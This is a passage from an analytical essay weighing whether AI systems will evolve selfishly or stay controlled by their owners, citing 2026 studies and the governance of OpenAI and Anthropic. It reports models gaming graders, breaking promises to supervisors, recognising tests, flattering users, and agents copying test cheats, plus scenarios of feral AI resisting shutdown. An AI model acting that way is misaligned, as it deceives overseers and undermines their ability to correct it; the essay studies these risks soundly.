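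*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, describes three cases in which competition made products or factories more dangerous. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and manufacture the Pinto in only 25 months. The car's fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision. Boeing, competing with Airbus, introduced new flight-control software without adequate testing or pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. In Bhopal, India, a subsidiary of Union Carbide cut spending on maintenance and training as its profits fell. A gas leak there in 1984 killed thousands.

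These cases suggest that competition rewards safety when customers bear the danger and can see it. Airline passengers bear it, and crashes make headlines. Buyers of the Pinto bore the danger but couldn't easily see it. Most of the victims in Bhopal were not customers, so the company had no sales to lose by endangering them. An agent that breaks the law to enrich its owner is closer to the factory in Bhopal than to an airline, because other people suffer the harm.

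Nuclear power is a poor test of unrestrained competition, since no company can gain by building a reactor that fails to get a licence. Boudry and Friederich also mention analysts who think safety rules are now so strict that they have significantly hampered the industry. If those analysts are right, the rules made reactors safer but also helped more dangerous energy sources, such as coal, keep their share of the market. Hendrycks fears this kind of result when strict rules apply to only some competitors.

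Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than either technology. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, and regulators can deal with each. AI has so many uses that nobody is likely to foresee every danger. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason why a wide range of uses should favour selfishness in particular. More uses also mean more people testing the systems against more requirements.

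They also concede that engineers understand aeroplanes far better than they understand neural networks. They compare AI developers to breeders before modern genetics, who could select for traits without knowing how inheritance worked. Such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but humans still directed it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an AI system, unlike a potato, might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

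Military buyers are a further exception, since they may want aggressive machines. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes hypothetical leaders who estimate a 10% risk of losing control of superhuman AI with autonomous weapons and a 99% chance of losing a war without them. They might well accept the 10% risk, even if losing control could lead to human extinction. The figures are invented, but they show how people who select machines can make every decision deliberately and still feel they have no alternative.

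Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went feral, reproducing and competing without supervision for many generations, they could be expected to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Systems might go feral by accident, or because someone deliberately set up a contest. Domingos imagines such a contest in a walled park of ten thousand square miles, where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves.

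AI systems that escaped human control might instead plan their own development. Boudry and Friederich argue that this would not be blind selection either, since the systems would choose their successors with foresight. That is correct, but it offers people little comfort, because humans would no longer make those choices.

### The exchange in PNAS

Müller and colleagues published their paper on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 20 April 2026. They warn that AI development may be moving from breeder settings towards ecosystem settings, where selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. AI therefore does not need great intelligence to be dangerous. In a statement, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the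 mammals it infects.

The April paper also replies to Boudry and Friederich, arguing in a passage Boudry quotes that selection continues after a developer has released a docile model. Online platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention or evade filters, attackers may favour versions that are good at attacking, and markets may reward early release over safety. This later selection could bring back traits the developer had bred out.

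Boudry responded in Quillette in May and in a longer essay, then condensed the argument into a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, published in July. The commentary agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but calls the April paper's assessment of how close it is "overstated". In the longer essay, Boudry answers the point about later selection by saying that people who breed AI to attack others or to hold their attention are still breeders. Tobacco companies likewise designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the harm came from their pursuit of profit rather than from blind evolution. This is a good defence of the distinction between breeding and blind selection, but it does not reduce the harm, and it shifts the blame from selection to the machines' owners.

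The April paper raised the possibility that AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus's lineage had been evolving in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have controlled the evolution of AI from the start.

In their reply, published on 2 July, Müller and colleagues explained that the comparison with Wuhan concerned regulation. In their view, scientists had known before the pandemic how new diseases could pass from animals to humans, and stricter rules could have limited the risk. They also argued that deception gives an AI system leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or arose in training. A system could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including making copies of itself that vary and pass on their differences, which would make uncontrolled evolution possible.

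The reply begins, however, with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the reply argues that policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. It describes as alarming the fact that its authors' intuition agrees with that of Hendrycks. But this agreement provides little independent confirmation, because both reason from the same theory.

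In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. Denmark, for example, suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry admits that a narrower principle, reserved for catastrophic and irreversible risks, may be reasonable.

Boudry argues that a deceiver in biology must have something at stake. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes spread if the markings fool predators. Boudry thinks a language model has no such stake, because successfully deceiving people doesn't affect how much it spreads.

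Developers keep the versions of a model that score well, and customers keep paying for the ones they like. Hendrycks points out that a product can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. If a model gains users by exaggerating what it has achieved, it benefits from the exaggeration without needing to know it, just as a moth can benefit from its colouring.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on several points. Both distinguish breeding from blind selection, and neither believes that meeting Lewontin's conditions is enough to make a system selfish. Both think blind evolution of AI would be dangerous, and that attempts to wipe out escaped systems would favour those hardest to find. Boudry also supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

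They still disagree about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues think current research is approaching uncontrolled evolution, while Boudry thinks AI remains entirely domesticated. Neither side has a way to measure how close it is, a problem Rana and Singh raised in the same journal on 10 July. They argued that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings will be hard to use in regulation without measurable thresholds. The two sides also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence weakens human control, and whether thousands of independent users count as many breeders or as an ecosystem.

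Boudry and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also disagree about how bad feral AI would be. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which docile AI systems help hunt down feral ones. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The Centre predicts that an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

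Boudry's comparison with parasites holds only as long as AI systems depend on people. A parasite dies if it kills its last host, but a competitor for land or electricity loses nothing when its rival disappears. Boudry acknowledges that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but argues that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI as well as with people. That defence works only if the domesticated systems stay loyal and at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

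### Whether breeders have a choice

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that AI systems can vary, spread and pass on their traits. Hendrycks's argument also depends on the premise that competition stops people from choosing which traits to breed into them. Selection broadly favours selfishness in wild animals, but not in many domesticated ones. To know whether it favours selfishness in machines, we first have to know whether anyone is free to breed them for something else.

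Hendrycks says that anyone who accepts that natural selection will occur but considers it negligible must argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, there will be few different ones, and competition will be mild. Those conditions determine how strong selection is, but Boudry and Friederich mainly dispute its direction. Fierce competition among guide dog breeders would produce very gentle dogs. Likewise, if customers and regulators reliably punished ruthless agents, stronger competition would make AI more docile.

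Competition would take the choice away only if ruthless agents outperformed docile ones even after fines and lost customers. Companies or countries that refused to use ruthless agents would also have to fall so far behind that their refusal made little difference to the outcome, and there would have to be no authority that could impose the same rules on every competitor. Commercial aviation doesn't meet these conditions, because regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft whoever owns it. Rival armed states come much closer, since no authority stands above them and a country that loses a war may not get another chance to choose. Most businesses fall in between, depending on how well the law is enforced and who suffers the harm.

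The same premise matters to the ownership account because the people who choose which machines to copy are usually the machines' owners or work for them. If rivals can force a company to adopt a ruthless agent, its owners and its safety engineers have both lost some control. Otherwise, the owners can still select machines for whatever traits they want, which may include obedience to themselves and indifference to everyone else.

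## What decides which AI systems spread today

Owners can breed machines for obedience only if they control which traits get copied. Several experiments from 2026, and OpenAI's troubles with one popular model, show how much of that control they have now. Training makes some behaviours more common and others rarer. After deployment, agents imitate one another, and users and companies decide which models stay in use.

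### Selection inside training

Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a set of software tests, a check of the final answer or another AI model. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats the answers a model might give as a population. Selection can therefore act within a single model that its developer keeps updating, which earlier seemed to be a population of one with nothing to select from. Each training step raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others, so an answer's fitness is its new probability divided by its old one. The Price equation then applies to training. For a trait that is visible in the answer itself, such as flattery,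 the transmission term is zero because the update doesn't change how flattering a given answer is.

If 40% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of each of those answers by 1.2, the share rises to 48%. The covariance between fitness and flattery is (0.4 × 1.2) − (1 × 0.4) = 0.08, which accounts for the whole rise. This can happen even if the grader doesn't reward flattery, as long as flattering answers score well for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads this way a hitchhiker, and compare it to traits of the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred from 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

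To test the equation, the researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on choosing the correct answer. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Suggestions had almost no effect on models from the 10% and 25% runs, or on models trained without any. The equation's running total came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where a model that always followed wrong suggestions would score 1.

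Nobody asked for a gullible model, but people wrote the four-option questions on which following a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing. They could also penalise gullibility once they noticed it, as Soubki and colleagues propose. The equation is less useful for noticing it, because it accounts for changes between one version and the next but does not forecast them.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar rule for whole solutions. A solution's probability changes in proportion to its current probability times a fitness term that depends on rewards, plus some noise. Biologists use nearly the same formula, the replicator equation, for competing types in a population. Training of this kind therefore can't amplify a strategy the model never tries.

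### Learning to please the grader

The trait that worries researchers most is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whatever its developers intended. There is reason to expect this trait to spread, because guessing what the grader will reward helps on almost any graded task, whereas a trick for passing one kind of software test helps only on that kind of test.

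*Physics of RL* explores the idea with a toy mathematical model in which more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely. With enough variety, reward-seeking becomes dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. If this holds for real systems, developers face a trade-off, because they vary the tasks to make models useful for more kinds of work.

Most arguments about which traits will spread are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for testing them. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning (RL). Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research.

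Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that pursues its grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty, while in the other's these preferences were swapped.

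Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and left out the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run.

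Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the models because a capable model may recognise a test if its instructions describe the grader's preferences. In one case GPT-5.5 recognised a test and wrote the code the way users were said to like it.

The result is evidence against a simple version of the ownership account. OpenAI owned the model, the grader and the computers, and training still produced a model that would disregard the wishes it attributed to OpenAI's leaders. But the same model was honest 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An owner who controls the grader, and the model's beliefs about it, therefore has considerable power over a reward-seeker, but would lose that power wherever the model believed nobody was grading it.

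According to Redwood Research, training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. Wanting reward is only one motive that training can select in this way. Its *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of such motives and says it is far from certain that any will arise. Developers can sometimes make well-meaning motives almost as successful in training, for instance by telling a model that a certain shortcut is allowed, so that taking it is no longer disobedience.

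Two further studies suggest that breeders' choices matter a great deal. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, describes an Anthropic study from August 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face, attention had turned to malformed or impossible training tasks that mainly taught models to cheat. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst such tasks they could find. This model, "Hacker Opus", cheated inventively on graded work but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. However, it would help with the plot if the researchers added a message announcing a grade and made a grader clearly visible.

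OpenAI researchers tried the opposite, mixing a small amount of training in truthfulness, fairness and similar traits into the usual RL, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training*. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, and later attempts to train it into harmful behaviour had less effect. By these benchmarks, the breeding worked, but a reward-seeking model might also do well on many of them, because a benchmark is a kind of grader.

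### Cheating that spreads between agents

Traits can also spread among agents whose weights never change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models, fixing each experiment's predictions and analysis in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

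Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the difference to a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't see the sentence.

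Agents cheated far more often when they saw that an earlier cheat had been accepted. Among agents whose shared record showed one, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures come from live teams, and some of the gap may exist because some problems were easier to cheat on. But Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record directly. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% in a second, and from 17% to 58% in a third.

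Catching the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though the cheat was almost always labeled "rejected". Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so the next agent could learn how to pass even from a rejected cheat.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters was 12% after the same number of rounds.

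The owners of these agents had given them a written rule against cheating, but cheating spread anyway, with no human choosing any of the copies. That is the kind of process the selection account describes. In the networks that worked on a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. In a separate experiment, cheating carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

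The habit therefore lasted within a conversation but hardly passed to a successor through notes. A company could accidentally strengthen this inheritance by keeping accepted work in a permanent memory or training its next model on that work. Vaid acknowledges that it is not known whether lasting misbehaviour would follow.

Human decisions still made a large difference. A company can run hidden tests before it accepts any code, as Vaid recommends, and can also choose a different model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But brand isn't a reliable guide for buyers. In another 2026 study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

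### Selection by users and companies

Users select models through their ratings, which can become part of the training, and through their business, which keeps a product going. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses a simple model of learning from ratings. In each situation, the learner ends up performing a task as often as people reward it for doing so. If 70% of people reward it, it performs the task 70% of the time, even if they would regret their approval on reflection.

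On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. On 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

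The users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down were judging single answers, not choosing the character of a model that hundreds of millions of people would use, so their selection was unconscious in Darwin's sense. OpenAI's staff, however, chose deliberately to release the update. Automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests that could block a launch measured flattery. Staff relied on the evaluations and trial results despite the testers' concerns, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. They reversed it after public complaints.

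In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had grown attached to the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

GPT-4o stayed in use about six months longer because people liked it. Under Hendrycks's definition, its warmth was a selfish trait because it helped keep the model in use, although the model did not organise the protest. The trait also outlasted the model. OpenAI said feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had shaped the personality of later versions of GPT-5.

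The episode fits the ownership account better than the selection account, because OpenAI made every decision to release, withdraw, restore or retire the model. Users had influence only because the company wanted to keep them. But OpenAI didn't know what it was selecting for until the public was using the result, and it could correct the mistake quickly because flattery is easy to see.

### Delegating the breeder's work

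Developers now give some of their own work to the AI systems they develop. Claude, for example, writes most of the code at Anthropic, its developer.

Engineers still direct the work and review the results, but they may not be able to review everything thoroughly. Suppose an engineer's agents produce 20 times as much code as the engineer used to write, and the engineer can check code ten times as fast as they used to write it. Checking one day's output would take two days, so the engineer would have to skip some of it or let other machines check it.

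An agent that designs the tasks or the grader for a training run helps decide what the run rewards, but an agent that only writes code for the run does not. The malformed tasks behind the Hacker Opus study show how much can depend on how tasks are designed.

Companies may also have a competitive reason to delegate more. In the newsletter post *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon and who argues that betting on the machine future has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades, and that organisations end up giving more of themselves to it whatever their original goals. This is a version of the selection account, but it includes no data. Mowshowitz also reports that Apollo Research wants governments to collect reports on how much of the development process companies have automated, which would help to test the claim.

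### Which decisions people still make

An AI system needs several things at once to evolve without a breeder. Rana and Singh list five that regulators should look for, and people still control part of each: copying, traits that persist from copy to copy, a source of variation, selection pressure, and access to the outside world.

| | What people decide | What happens without a human decision |
|---|---|---|
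| Copies | Which models to release, and how large a budget agents get | Some agents start further agents to share a task |
| Persistence | Which weights, data and memories the next version receives | Agents imitate one another's work within a task |
| Variation | The aims of a training run | Models write most of the code at Anthropic, and some agents rewrite their own instructions |
| Selection | What graders should reward, and which models to withdraw | Graders score individual attempts, and hitchhiking traits spread with the winners |
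| Access | Which accounts and tools an agent may use | Agents occasionally break in, as at Hugging Face |

The entry on variation includes systems such as Continual Harness, whose agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness as a sign of urgency. The entry on copies leaves out the self-copying that Müller and colleagues reported, because it happened in tests.

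People still make the rare decisions, such as whether to release a model, but have automated those that come up millions of times, such as whether an attempt at a task was good enough. None of the experiments involved rival companies, so they do not show whether competition would stop an owner from fixing a bad grader or slowing down to review more code. They do show that owners can lose track of which traits they are selecting even without pressure from rivals. OpenAI was able to withdraw a flattering model within days because users complained, but users would have no reason to complain about a reward-seeking model as long as its grader rewarded the right things.

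## What it means to own and control machines

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because it owned the model. Subscribers had paid to use ChatGPT but had no right to decide which models it offered, so they could only complain or cancel. The ownership account depends on the differences between using a machine, owning it and being able to make it do what one wants.

### Income and residual control

An owner normally has two rights over an asset: to receive the income it earns and to decide how to use it. The right to decide is hard to define because owners give up parts of it whenever they sign a contract. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The costs and benefits of ownership*, distinguish the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights over everything it leaves out. Contracts have gaps because listing every possible situation would cost too much. In their theory, owning an asset means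 having bought the residual rights over it.

Suppose a hospital rents an AI system to read X-rays. The contract covers the price, the number of scans and patient privacy, but not whether the developer may substitute a cheaper version that makes different mistakes. The developer makes that decision because it owns the system, but the hospital would decide if it had bought the system outright.

One party can acquire residual rights only if another gives them up, and Grossman and Hart argue that this loss always does some harm. A cloud computing company that buys an AI laboratory can steer the research towards its own products, but the laboratory's managers then have less reason to work hard because other people will decide how their work is used. In their theory, the purchase happens if control improves the buyer's management more than losing control harms the seller's.

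Most AI systems have several owners, because each consists of several assets. A developer owns the weights, a cloud company may own the chips that run them, and a customer owns the bank account that the agent spends from. The cloud company can refuse to renew a lease and the customer can close the account, but neither can retrain the model.

Effective control is the ability to make a machine or firm do what one wants. It often comes with legal ownership but can exist without it, as when a thief copies a model's weights and controls the copy. Owners can also lack full control, as when a company's agents fool the system that grades their work.

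### Managers and shareholders

The second case is a principal–agent problem. A principal relies on an agent who wants something different and whose behaviour the principal can't fully observe. Shareholders may want profit, for instance, while their chief executive wants a larger company or a quieter life. Shareholders can pay the chief executive partly in shares, or spend money on auditors, but neither fully solves the problem. Models that seek reward instead of doing what their developers intended show that reinforcement learning has the same weakness as performance pay.

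The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that this problem had changed who ran American business. Shares in the largest companies had become so widely scattered that no shareholder had enough votes to direct the managers. AT&T's largest shareholder owned less than 1% of the company. Berle and Means classified 44% of the 200 largest companies outside banking as controlled by their managers. In about another fifth of these companies, a small group kept control through a legal device, such as selling nonvoting shares to the public.

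"The owners will rule" can therefore refer to individual owners or to owners as a class. A single owner with all the votes can direct a company alone, but may die or go bankrupt, while the class survives the loss of any member. Owners are a ruling class if their shared control of productive property or the state lets them set terms for everyone else. They don't have to conspire to do this. Landlords, for example, compete for tenants, yet they all benefit from laws that allow eviction.

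Managers can run a company while owning little of it, as long as nobody dismisses them. The state decides whose claims to ownership the courts will enforce, and it can also become an owner. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick cites reports from June 2026 that the head of an AI company had proposed selling the US government a stake in the company. Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, objects that the government would then be regulating a company whose profits it shared.

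### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and added a commercial company in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the commercial part into a public benefit corporation, which has to consider a stated mission and other people's interests as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees the remaining 47%. But the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time. The chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly took no shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

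If the owners of machines form a ruling class, a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation is an unusual member. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) dates that figure to the end of 2025 and reports grants of about $41 million that year. The grants equal roughly 0.025% of the stake, although the Foundation can't spend shares without selling them. A charity's legal purpose doesn't determine when or how much of its wealth reaches the public.

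In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) explains that Altman or a deputy decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release even if the model meets the company's safety standards, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

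The legal right to control a company does not guarantee actual control, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with its members. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed hard for his return, Altman came back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the votes to dismiss him, but the company needed its employees' work and its investors' money. If machines had been doing most of that work, the revolt would have mattered less, and the board might have won unless the investors alone could defeat it.

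Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, separates income from control more deliberately. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares, four of which are most relevant here.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
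| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The founders together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, according to the list in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. The founders therefore own roughly a tenth of the company, but they hold a majority of the votes on most matters. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and would keep the Class F vote if they did.

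Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can decide. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which companies have traditionally used to slow hostile takeovers.

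The founders can't choose most of the directors, because that power belongs to the trust. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, but the founders helped select the first ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

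Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the founders and the trust might differ from theirs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Shareholders in Berle and Means's time often lost control because there were so many of them, whereas Anthropic's new shareholders knowingly bought shares that could never outvote the founders. Such arrangements are becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

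Neither company could train its models without enormous computing power. Butterick cites an estimate of $700 billion for capital spending on AI in 2026. A few companies account for most such spending, led by Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, while Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. Amazon and Google can't use their Class N shares to choose Anthropic's directors. But a company that supplies a laboratory's computers may not need votes to influence it, because the owner of a data centre decides who uses it next when a contract for computing power ends.

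### The argument that owners will rule

The reasoning behind the ownership account runs as follows:

1. Machines have no aims of their own that affect the outcome.
2. They do what their owners direct.
3. Law and force uphold the owners' title.
4. Owners share enough interests to act alike on the questions that matter to them all.
5. If machines do most of the work and make most of the decisions, their owners therefore dominate everyone else.

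Marx made much of this argument in *Capital Volume One* about nineteenth-century textile mills and engineering works. He called machinery "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes", and relied largely on the words of employers and their admirers. James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer, told a commission on trade unions that he had responded to the long engineers' strikes of 1851 by bringing in automatic machine tools that a boy could supervise. He cut the number of men from 1,500 to 750 and considerably increased his profits. Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system, praised an automatic spinning machine as an invention that would "restore order among the industrious classes".

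Marx also argued that machinery was passing into fewer hands. Between 1861 and 1868, the number of cotton factories in the United Kingdom fell from 2,887 to 2,549 and employment fell by about 50,000, while the number of spindles grew by 1.6 million. These figures are weaker evidence than Nasmyth's testimony because they start near the peak of a boom and cover the American Civil War, which caused a cotton shortage. Between 1857 and 1868, the number of factories rose from 2,210 to 2,549 and employment rose by about 22,000.

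Marx argued that a machine by itself shortens the work, but an employer can use it to lengthen the working day. Some economists concluded that if the machines themselves did no harm, there was nothing to complain about. Marx compared these economists to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, telling a jury that the knife was at fault and asking whether they would abolish knives.

Butterick applies the same reasoning to AI and borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. The mechanical tomato harvester was so expensive that only growers with plenty of capital could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs were lost. The people who owned harvesters did well, as the ownership account predicts. But the growers who lost their businesses had been owners too, and they lost them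 because they couldn't compete with the machine, so the case supports the selection account at least as well.

In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, the economist Richard Freeman uses a thought experiment to show that a robot's effect on workers depends on who owns it. He asks readers to imagine a robot that can do their job and earn what they earn. If they own the robot, they keep their income and their working hours become free time. If somebody else owns it, they lose the job and have to look for work at lower pay.

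Freeman's example from universities complicates this. A recorded calculus course can replace lecturers around the world, and a lecturer benefits only by owning rights in the course. The thousands of lecturers it replaces could at best each own a small share, which would bring some income but little control. Freeman's thought experiment therefore explains owners' wealth better than their power.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang uses the ownership account to explain the fear of AI itself. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) reports his argument that Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". In his view, they expect a superintelligent machine to stop at nothing because they run their own companies that way. In a later interview, quoted in NDIAS's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker,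 Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about "how capitalism will use technology against us".

This says little about what machines will do, even if it may be good psychology. The blog post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replies that fusion power plants resemble stars, yet nobody concludes that there will never be fusion power. A belief can also be true even if people hold it for bad reasons. Chiang's comparison also weakens the ownership account, because if a company really will stop at nothing to grow, it isn't obvious that its shareholders control it either.

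### Whether the argument holds

Some machines already have dispositions that nobody chose, such as the reward-seeking that grew during OpenAI's training run. A defender of the ownership account can answer that these matter only if they change who receives the income or makes the decisions. That answer is reasonable for now, because today's models own nothing and depend on companies for their computers. It will stop being reasonable if machines acquire money or computing power that their owners can't take back.

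The claim that machines do what their owners direct is harder to defend, because a badly misaligned system doesn't follow directions. The best reply is that owners have never needed perfect obedience. Employees waste time, steal and go on strike, and companies still make their shareholders rich. If an agent earned $100 an hour and misused $5 of it, its owner would keep $95 and could look for a better agent. This reply works for faults that are small and easy to notice, but not if the replacement is another copy with the same fault, or if the agent keeps the accounts that would reveal the fault.

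Customers give most of the instructions a commercial model receives, but the developer keeps residual control because it can forbid certain uses and close the accounts of people who ignore the rules. Developers of open-weight models give up that control.

Owners also need the state to recognise and enforce their property rights. OpenAI completed its restructuring only after nearly a year of discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and its agreement with California confirmed the Foundation's power over the company's board. A government that can set such terms could set harsher ones, or seize the company. The ownership account therefore holds only if owners influence the government or the government has its own reasons to protect them.

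*My cover story in Jacobin* suggests that AI developers become harder to restrain as their systems become more valuable. Switching off a dangerous model might eventually be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. If enough people had invested in the model, it wouldn't have to defend itself, because they would resist shutting it down. This supports the view that machines would displace humans through their owners' interests, as long as those who control armed force continue to respect property.

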